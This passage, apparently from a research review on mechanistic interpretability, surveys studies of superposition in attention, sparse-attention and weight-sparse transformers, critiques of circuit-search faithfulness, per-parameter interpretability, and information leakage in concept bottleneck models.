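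Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features shared between layers by training sparse autoencoders on two layers' value vectors, which attention heads copy from. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. This may be partly because both layers read from the residual stream, and much of its content may persist from one layer to the next.

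In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 12 heads in each attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with about 6,000 simpler ones. Each new head writes along one direction, and only 64 contribute on any token. The researchers then worked out which original heads each new one came from.

According to their appendix, about half of the new heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and the rest from more. The main text instead gives the share spread over several heads as about 25%, so the exact share is unclear.

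Even the lower figure would be substantial, but not every shared unit is evidence of superposition. One of the new heads performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two original heads. Both of those heads also perform induction, so they may just be redundant.

Other researchers train sparse autoencoders on the output of an attention layer. He et al. cite two such studies that found features to which several heads contributed. This method is limited because the autoencoder receives only the sum of the heads' outputs, so a feature isn't tied to fixed heads, and their contributions can change from one prompt to the next.

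To trace a single connection, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, calculate how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another. For an earlier feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a later one with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$a_s a_t \,(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s)\cdot \mathrm{attention}_h,$$

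where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices and the last factor is its attention from the later token to the earlier one. If one head is responsible, its term is much larger than the others.

Small groups of heads often perform a task together. After a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the next "Aunt" with "Sally". To stop this, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the inputs to between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When they kept the attention patterns of the remaining heads fixed, they had to alter the inputs to fewer than half as many. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start doing so.

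This could be redundancy, with several heads each able to perform the same function, rather than one feature divided among them. Redundancy makes attention hard to audit, because removing one head may have little effect even if that head normally matters.

Luger and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of a feature spread across attention heads, though they suspected that such features exist. They would count as an example a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The earlier results are statistical and don't identify such a case. Superposition in attention is therefore likely but unproven even in ordinary models, and researchers have no established baseline for measuring an increase.

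### Making attention sparse instead

Another approach constrains attention and leaves the MLP layers free. *Gated Attention Blocks*, an early attempt from a 2023 training programme, was designed to remove superposition between heads. It worked on one layer at a time and could not handle features spread across layers.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and added a gate to every connection between two tokens in each attention head. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Each gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key vectors for the two tokens and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit. If the loss rises above the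 limit, the penalty on open gates automatically weakens.

GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, with a target loss of 3.50, compared with a loss of 3.48 before. The larger OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 before. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, down from 61 heads. Across the tasks tested, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

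Some of the connections that disappeared probably had little effect. In ordinary GPT-2, much of the attention in later layers goes to the first token of the text, and in the sparse version this stops almost entirely after the first few layers. But making the model sparse also reorganized it, since only 40 to 50% of the most important heads on two tasks were the same before and after.

Draye and colleagues also updated the MLP weights during this training, so computation could have moved from attention into the neurons. They compared circuit sizes, which doesn't show whether individual neurons became more mixed. Each remaining connection could also carry more information than before. A head in GPT-2 copies 64 numbers from each token it reads, and a penalty on the number of connections doesn't keep features separate within them.

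The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists displaced superposition as the main limitation of SoLU but not of this method. For sparse attention, it lists the main limitation as the need to start from a trained language model. The omission of displaced superposition isn't evidence that it is absent, since a study of circuit size would not detect it.

### Has mixing moved into attention?

None of the work cited here shows that constraining MLP neurons increases mixing in attention. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure attention, and the studies that measured it examined ordinary models.

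The closest observation, from Brian Chen and Chris Olah in Anthropic's 2024 notes, concerns the residual stream. They trained a one-layer model to have sparse activations. One rarely active neuron responded mainly to "it's", to "and/", and to "many of" or "some of". No other neuron fired to tell these cases apart, yet the model made sensible predictions for each because the output layer reads the neuron together with the residual stream. Chen and Olah call this superposition between the neuron and the stream, and warn that a method that produces it may leave researchers worse off, since the stream has no natural units to inspect.

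They tested the role of the stream by training another sparse model whose output layer could read only the MLP layer. This prevented the neurons from relying on the stream but severely limited the model's performance.

It isn't clear that sparsity moved anything in the first model. The residual stream of any one-layer transformer carries the current token to the output, so it could distinguish "it's" from "and/" even if sparsity hadn't changed it. Chen and Olah don't report whether neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss depend less on the stream. The neuron was also visibly mixed, and a description that gave it one meaning would probably have failed the test that Korznikov and colleagues used. The high scores in the Sparse Transformer suggest that such neurons are uncommon there, but they don't measure the attention heads.

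Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 of their models, trained from the same random seed on the same data in the same order, so the models needed to look for displacement into attention already exist. One could fit multi-token transcoders to the attention layers of the main sparse model and the ordinary model with the same loss, then repeat the single-head comparison in both. If the limit on neurons pushes features into attention, restricting each feature to one head should do more damage in the sparse model. The two models have the same number of heads and the same residual stream width, so the comparison is fairly clean. But a single pair of models would be weak evidence, so the test would need copies trained from other seeds.

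### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models use a related kind of sparsity, for efficiency rather than interpretability. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested whether the neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those of ordinary models.

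One study trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or LaTeX code, from the activations of between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model probably has a neuron devoted to that concept. Across 12 models, single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as larger groups, while single neurons in ordinary models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 1 billion active parameters, beat an ordinary model from the same family with 7 billion. Models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token also tended to do better.

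The comparison favours experts in some ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, any expert, which gives these models many more chances to score well by luck. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens contain the concept, a classifier that always answers yes scores 0.95 on F1, the measure they used, without learning anything from the neurons. Unless they rebalanced the examples afterwards, some of the high scores may reflect the router's selection of tokens. Korznikov and colleagues are more sceptical about these models, whose active units they describe as still polysemantic.

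The router restricts which neurons a token can use, but not attention or the residual stream. Herbst and colleagues tested only neurons inside experts, so we can't tell from their results whether more monosemantic neurons come with more superposition elsewhere. They acknowledge that some superposition probably remains and that features could also be spread between experts. They matched models by the number of active parameters rather than by loss, so testing whether superposition moves elsewhere would require new comparisons as well as new measurements.

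## Weight-sparse transformers, where nearly every part is constrained

The designs described so far each constrain one kind of component and leave the others unchanged. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a design with far fewer unconstrained parts for superposition to move into. They train transformers in which most entries of every weight matrix are zero, including the attention, MLP and token embedding matrices.

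### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and they learn to predict Python code. Each training step starts with an ordinary Adam update to all the weights, then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to keep.

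Every weight may be nonzero at the start of training. The share allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Because Gao and colleagues fix the number of nonzero weights, they can widen a model without adding any, which gives it more neurons and more stream coordinates (which they call channels) for its features.

Sparse weights discourage mixing because the model can have only a limited number of nonzero weights. Each neuron that reads or writes a feature needs one weight if the feature occupies one channel, but 20 if the feature's direction is spread over 20 channels.

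This also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would turn sparse matrices into dense ones, which the training procedure doesn't allow. The stream's channels are therefore also under pressure to be monosemantic, whereas in SoLU and the Sparse Transformer only the MLP neurons were.

Gao and colleagues also limit activations, though only mildly. Their AbsTopK function keeps the quarter of the values that are largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. They apply it to what each block reads from the residual stream, to the queries, keys and values inside attention, to the MLP neurons, and to what each block writes back.

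Finally, the weight-sparse transformers use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm so that a zero in the residual stream stays zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so it turns (3, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), while RMSNorm turns it into (2, 0, 0, 0). RMSNorm still enlarges small vectors and shrinks large ones, so it does not remove the kind of amplification that caused concern in SoLU.

### What remains free

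The limits apply to what each block reads and writes, but not to the residual stream itself. Eight layers contain 16 blocks, each of which can write to a quarter of the channels. If each block's channels were chosen independently, only about 1% of all channels would receive nothing, since $0.75^{16} \approx 0.01$. The sum can therefore be dense even though each contribution is sparse, and Gao and colleagues note that the stream's entries are rarely exactly zero.

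Magnitudes are also unconstrained, because AbsTopK selects which values to keep but doesn't limit their size. One circuit uses magnitude to determine whether a list should close with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. It writes the average to a single channel, where a larger value means deeper nesting, and a head in layer 4 responds only if the value is high enough. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. The number of tokens a head can attend to is also unconstrained, which allows the layer 2 head to average over all the tokens so far.

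To test how much activation magnitudes matter, researchers replaced each node in a circuit with a switch between two fixed values. The circuit still worked for many tasks. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size, circuits generally tolerated the switches better when the model had more nonzero weights. So making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits, but those circuits seem to depend more on exact magnitudes. This may be a form of displacement, in which information moves from the pattern of active nodes into the strength of their activations. It isn't necessarily superposition, though, because a channel that measures nesting depth still represents a single property.

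Gao and colleagues deliberately added one unconstrained part, a dense table with a row and a column for each of the tokenizer's 2,048 tokens. At each position, the model adds the current token's row to its output scores. The table stores how often one token follows another, so the sparse weights don't have to. It has about 4.2 million entries, while the smallest models in their scaling comparison have 0.9 million nonzero weights elsewhere.

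The table is large but easy to read, because each entry concerns one pair of tokens. Gao and colleagues report that it lowers the loss and frees room in the neurons and attention heads. In the feature decoder of Jermyn and colleagues, training itself produced a dense component, a band of 65 neurons that each responded to most of the features. Building in a simple dense component, such as the table, might also make such a band unnecessary. Counting mixed neurons in models with and without the table would show whether it does.

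### Circuits with a sixteenth of the connections

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it, called a circuit. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and individual channels of a block's input or output, and its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes. During the search, they held every node outside the circuit at its average activation (mean ablation).

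The sparse models' circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges than those of dense models with about the same pretraining loss. When the researchers removed only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main components have 41 edges in total, so 32 edges are not used for this task.

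Counting edges favors sparse models, however. In a dense model, 100 neurons that each read the same 100 channels have 10,000 edges. If only 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, the same neurons and channels have about 100 edges, but a person still has just as many units to interpret.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found a gap of this kind in vision transformers that had 70% or 90% of their weights removed after training. Their circuits had about 3 times fewer weights than the dense model's at 70% and 9 times fewer at 90%. But the dense model's circuits used 15.0% of its nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The result may not apply to Gao's models, which are sparse during training and so may learn to organize their features differently. But it shows that pruning can remove most of a circuit's weights without reducing the number of nodes.

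According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights prevent. The researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### What kurtosis can show about the stream

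Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the residual stream after the last layer rose as the weights became sparser. If constraining the weights had pushed features into the stream as overlapping, spread-out directions, each channel would hold the sum of many small contributions, and the kurtosis should have fallen.

For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and a mean of zero, kurtosis is

$$\frac{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

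Kurtosis is about 3 when the entries follow a bell curve, as they tend to when each is the sum of many small, unrelated contributions. If $m$ of the $d$ entries are equally large and the rest are zero, kurtosis is $d/m$, so 30 active channels out of 2,048 give about 68. The averages that Gao and colleagues plot range from roughly 9 to 70, if their logarithmic scale uses natural logarithms. Activity in the sparser models is therefore concentrated in fewer channels, which is some evidence that superposition has not moved into the residual stream.

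But channels can have high kurtosis and still each represent several features. Suppose a model represents 20,000 rare features by assigning about ten to each of 2,048 channels, and 20 features are present at a time. The kurtosis would be about 100, even though every channel is polysemantic.

A single extreme channel can also dominate kurtosis. If 2,047 channels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a value of 20, kurtosis rises from 3 to about 57. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found such extreme channels in an ordinary transformer.

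Comparing sparse and dense models by kurtosis is even harder, because kurtosis depends on the choice of axes and a dense model's features need not line up with its channels. Some of the increase in kurtosis may therefore come from features lining up with channels rather than from less superposition.

The models in the kurtosis comparison don't have equal losses either. With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser models predict worse, so they may have dropped features. Kurtosis also rose when the researchers improved predictions by enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. But widening the stream increases $d$, which raises kurtosis even if the number of active channels, $m$, stays the same.

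### Concepts that still share nodes

Gao and colleagues report that superposition persists inside the constrained parts. A concept is often spread across several nodes that also do other work, especially in harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to the model, or that the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while a large sparse autoencoder has millions of features.

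They also checked whether nodes keep the same meaning outside the task. One output channel in the quotation-mark circuit keeps its meaning across the training data. It is positive inside double quotes, negative inside single quotes and near zero elsewhere. But they chose this example because it was unusually clean, and they say other nodes are less clean. They also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits seemed simple.

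Simplifying a circuit can conceal superposition. In the bracket circuit, attention layers 2 and 3 both write to the channel for nesting depth. Gao and colleagues wanted to leave out layer 3 and scale up layer 2, which is valid only if the two layers carry the same information. They tested this by replacing layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's, plus a constant. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The two layers are therefore mostly redundant, but layer 2 doesn't account for about a sixth of layer 3's effect on the loss.

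*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, argues that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions without interference weights. This holds only if each channel represents one feature, and the smeared concepts suggest that some represent more. When two neurons share a channel that carries two features, the neuron reading from it receives both. Sparse weights do make interference rarer. If one neuron writes to nine of 2,048 channels and another reads from nine, all chosen at random, there is a 96% chance that they share none, in which case the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every such weight is nonzero.

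### How the two kinds of sparsity interact

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues has dense weights and about 1 neuron in 1,000 active. Gao's sparsest models instead have 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero and 1 neuron in 4 active.

Gao and colleagues varied three settings separately and plotted circuit size against pretraining loss. Reducing the number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but higher loss. Increasing the total number of parameters improved the trade-off. Making activations sparser helped at first, but beyond some point other settings gave smaller circuits at the same loss.

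They conclude that sparse weights let more units be active at once without the features becoming polysemantic. This makes sense because with dense weights, a layer can represent a feature as a pattern across many neurons, and later layers can use as many connections as they need to read it. A strict limit on active neurons prevents this, but it also causes some features to be dropped or merged. Sparse weights leave few connections for reading such a pattern, so the limit on active neurons can be looser.

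The plots compare losses and circuit sizes, though, and don't directly measure how many features each neuron represents. A model with moderately mixed neurons could still have small circuits for 20 simple tasks.

### Circuits for a nonsense task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published on LessWrong in February 2026, Jacob Drori questions whether the small circuits reflect what the models compute. For this replication, done in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" when a sentence contains two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

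The main finding mostly held up. In both pronoun tasks, the sparse models' circuits also had fewer nodes than the dense model's, so their advantage was not limited to having fewer edges. In the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then changed the "he" or "she" task so that the right answers made no sense. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes. The search can therefore build a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, by selecting nodes that happen to produce the right output once the other nodes are removed.

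Some nodes also functioned differently in the circuits than in the full model. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in its circuit. In another circuit, a head attended equally to every token, although it attended strongly to the name in the full model.

For the sentences with two names, Drori ran the search 100 times on examples in which the names had opposite genders. Either name then determines the answer, so a circuit can do the task by using the wrong one. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss found such a circuit, which failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun in 81% of those cases.

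### Freezing the final normalization

Normalization helps explain how so few nodes can be enough. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 to the stream in the direction that favours the right token, and the whole stream has length 20. If normalization scales the stream to length 1, the right direction gets $2/20 = 0.1$. Suppose the search then keeps only two of these nodes and removes nearly everything else, which leaves a stream of length 0.4. After normalization, the right direction gets $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, five times what it got from all 20 nodes in the full model.

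Drori tested this by recording the scale of each normalization step in the full model and using the same scales in the pruned one. In the example, the two nodes would then contribute only $0.2/20 = 0.01$. As expected, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This suggests that the information for a task is often spread over many small contributions, most of which a small circuit leaves out.

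However, freezing the scales did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the sentences with two names, freezing improved performance on same-gender examples for a model with 3,072 channels but worsened it for one with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and warned that it could reflect lucky or unlucky search settings.

Unlike the original work, Drori set the removed nodes to zero in these tests, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the "he" or "she" circuit would then have had around 100 nodes. The problem with normalization probably doesn't depend on this choice, since Zhang used averages and still had to limit the amplification. Without that limit, the pruned vision models' circuits looked smaller than they did in a fair comparison.

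Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift each circuit's final output scores to fit the task, which can enlarge small contributions in a similar way. They say it is unclear whether this is justified, and they acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test in which removed nodes take random values from real text instead of their averages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless states that the ablations confirm the circuits are necessary and sufficient.

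Drori writes that the results "only show that the pruning algorithm is flawed" and does not regard them as a case against weight-sparse training. It is still unknown whether a better search would find smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones, and Drori lists this as a question for future work. For now, the 16-fold difference is weaker evidence against hidden mixing than it appears, because the search may have left out the nodes where the mixing occurs.

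When a search removes every node outside the circuit at once, it can pick a circuit for which the effects of those removals happen to cancel. One commenter on the post suggested removing random subsets of those nodes instead, or using a second optimizer to find the subset whose removal does the most damage, since a faithful circuit should work whichever of the supposedly irrelevant nodes are present. The commenter expected this to make freezing the normalization unnecessary too. The second optimizer needs limits, such as removing the same nodes for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

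### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. They give the most affected passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. For one weight, the best rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

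They test a rule by restoring the weight only on tokens where the rule applies, then only on the other tokens. A weight counts as interpretable if the first restoration undoes at least 75% of the damage and the second undoes at most 25%. The rule can apply to at most half of all tokens, which excludes rules that succeed by applying to almost every token.

The abstract says that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a single short description of this kind. The detailed results vary with the strictness of the test:

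| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the column for new text. The percentages are lower on the strictest test, but the relative gap is much wider, with sparse models scoring at least six times as high as dense ones. Sparse models still scored higher when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used other language models to write the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

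These results support weight-sparse training without relying on Drori's or Gao's search for circuits. But the comparison does not match the models by loss, and it covers only weights in MLP layers, so it can't show whether features have moved into the residual stream.

Many of the weights that fail the test may still be clean. Some have almost no effect on the loss, which makes their scores unreliable. Others need a more complex rule than the method allows. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, while a rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

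A neuron in Drori's sparse model shows how hard it can be to tell mixing from ordinary computation. Its values are highest on verbs of speech, such as "whispered", and lowest on "is" and "are". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 input weights and sorted them into five roles. Six raise the neuron's value on verbs of speech, three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to punctuation, and three respond to other specific words.

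They argue that the label "speech verbs" hides these separate functions. But a good detector for speech verbs has to exclude similar words, so several of the weights may serve the same purpose. The response to "is" and "are" also matters less than it seems, because these values are measured before the neuron's GeLU, which shrinks them almost to zero.

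## Concept bottleneck models and information carried in magnitudes

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its labels before training, whereas a label such as "speech verbs" is a researcher's guess about what a neuron does. The network must first predict a list of named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then compute its answer from those predictions alone.

Each unit in this layer is labeled with a single concept, but its output is a number whose exact value can carry information beyond that concept. Researchers call this leakage. They can measure it more directly than superposition in language models because the training data include the true value of every concept.

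### Training a network to use named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which gave the design its name, writes the network as $f(g(x))$. An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept predictions $\hat c$, and a predictor $f$ turns the predictions into an answer. Each training example includes the true concepts $c$ and the right answer $y$.

There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concepts and never sees the encoder's output. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the predictor then learns from its output. In joint training, both learn together by minimizing

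$$\lambda L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{answer}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. All three made about as few errors on the final task as ordinary networks.

The design also lets a person intervene. A radiologist who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct the unit for bone spurs, and the predictor then recomputes the answer.

The concept loss only measures how well each unit predicts its own concept. It doesn't constrain how the layers inside the encoder represent information, and it only weakly constrains small differences between values that all indicate that the concept is present.

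### Two values that both mean yes

Suppose a model must decide which of 100 animals can fly, and its only concept is "has wings".

| Animals | Number | Unit's value | Answer | Answer after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wings | 50 | 0.01 | No | No |
| Wings, cannot fly | 20 | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| Wings, can fly | 30 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

The unit classifies wings correctly every time, since 0.90 and 0.99 both count as yes. The predictor is also always correct, because it predicts "can fly" only when the unit's value is above 0.95. Rounding that value to 0 or 1 removes the difference between a penguin (0.90) and a sparrow (0.99). The best remaining rule is to predict that every winged animal flies, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 80%.

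We can also measure the leak in bits. Without the unit's value, the uncertainty about whether an animal flies is 0.88 bits. Knowing whether the animal has wings lowers this to 0.49 bits, and knowing the unit's exact value lowers it to zero. The last 0.49 bits come from a property that the label doesn't cover.

Leakage also makes interventions risky. If a user raises a penguin's concept score from 0.90 to 1, the model will predict that the penguin can fly.

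### Leakage without a motive

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reported that the concept units did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Joint training was an obvious possible cause, because it rewards the encoder for including information beyond the concepts that helps the predictor.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the encoder was trained without the task labels. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so the concept labels carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network still predicted odd or even with 69% accuracy from the encoder's two concept probabilities, where guessing would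 give 50%.

The probabilities leaked information because they depend on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between fours and other digits. They therefore indicate roughly where the image lies relative to the others, which helps predict parity.

Joint training can make the problem worse when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and trained a model to predict whether at least two were true. The model had units for only two concepts but reached an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. The highest AUC possible from the true values of those two concepts is 0.875, so the two units were also carrying information about the third.

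Adding an unlabelled unit did not fix this, because the unit did not consistently capture the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the other two instead. Removing correlations between concepts didn't work either, partly because the purity check used one summary number per concept while the predictor received a much larger representation. The SoLU study had a similar mismatch, since its evaluators scored activations before LayerNorm enlarged the small ones.

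### What rounding removes

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used rounding on datasets whose concepts were uninformative by design. The model classified examples accurately with unrounded concepts, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5 when the concepts were rounded, so the whole advantage had come from leakage.

On other data, a drop after rounding is harder to interpret because rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as a model's 60% estimate that a blurry bird has black wings. To keep some of this uncertainty, the 2022 work ran the encoder repeatedly with random units switched off, rounded the concepts each time and averaged the results. Accuracy stayed low on the uninformative concepts but recovered on tasks where uncertainty mattered.

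Concepts rounded to yes or no can also be informative. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of such concepts, chosen to be random and meaningless, captured much about the digits, and they concluded that leakage may always be a problem. Later definitions would not count this as leakage, because the true values of those random concepts carry the same information.

### Measuring the gap between label and content

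*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the unrounded concepts give about the answer beyond what the rounded ones give:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

Here $c$ stands for the rounded concepts, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For the winged animals, this is the 0.49 bits calculated above.

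Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores. For each concept, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The "has wings" unit scores $0.49/0.88 \approx 0.55$. The interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts. It asks whether two predicted concepts are more informative about each other than their true values are.

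Ordinary accuracy can miss large differences in leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes, each with a different value of $\lambda$. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of that predictor.

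This replacement test can also miss leakage, and its result depends on which values encode the leaked information. In the example with wings, a predictor trained on true concepts gets 80% right, and the leaky predictor does too when given true concepts, so the shortfall is zero. If the unit had instead used 0.90 for animals that fly and 0.99 for those that don't, the leaky predictor would predict that nothing flies when given true concepts. It would get 70% right, a shortfall of 10 points. The two codes leak the same information, and CTL is 0.55 for both.

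Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. But CTL measures one concept at a time, so it would miss a case in which two units carry information about the answer only in combination.

Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to test what increases leakage. Removing concepts that the task needed increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear predictor for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage, but never to zero, and beyond some point training began to fail.

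The concept loss does little about this, so *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty on any information in a unit beyond its own concept. The penalty also applies to the range of values that the usual loss leaves free.

### Information that moves into concept vectors

Concept embedding models give each concept two vectors, $\hat c^+$ for present and $\hat c^-$ for absent, along with a probability $\hat c$. The predictor receives the mixture

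$$\hat c\,\hat c^+ + (1 - \hat c)\,\hat c^-.$$

The concept loss applies only to the probability. As long as the vectors yield the right probability, they can contain anything else that helps.

Parisini and colleagues strengthened the concept supervision by raising $\lambda$ and by substituting true concepts more often during training. Leakage in the probabilities fell, but each vector became more informative about the other concepts. They conclude that the leaked information had in effect moved from the probabilities into the vectors.

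This comes closer to measuring displacement than anything available for SoLU or the sparse transformers, because stronger pressure on one component coincided with a change in another. But the score for the vectors does not subtract the information the true concepts carry about each other, so where concepts are correlated, a vector that predicts its own concept better will also predict the others better. The comparison also didn't match the models by loss.

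The predictor relies heavily on whatever the vectors contain. Parisini and colleagues report that in earlier experiments on bird images, removing up to 90% of the labelled concepts had almost no effect on accuracy.

Interventions can also be misleading here. Correcting a concept selects the vector that matches the concept's true value. Parisini and colleagues found that in two of five datasets, this vector carried more information about the answer than the other one. A correction may therefore improve the answer by selecting a more informative vector, even if the predictor makes little use of the concept itself.

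A model can also get a low leakage score by ignoring its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck had a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 and a concept embedding model had 0.098, each from a single training run. A design called ECBM scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low score for the concept units therefore means little unless the prediction passes through them.

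### A separate channel for the remainder

Some researchers prefer to give the missing information its own unlabelled channel beside the named concepts rather than try to eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues list several such designs, including a 2022 proposal by Havasi and co-workers, but warn that the model may come to depend on the unlabelled channel and bypass the concepts, which would make it little different from an ordinary network.

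*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the risk is manageable and often worth taking, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. An independently trained bottleneck with 22 concepts identified bird species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with the same concepts and 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and predicted the concepts almost as well.

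Such a large side channel made corrections to the concepts nearly useless, so Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that penalizes wrong answers when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. This rewards the predictor for using the concept units, and corrections then improved the answers.

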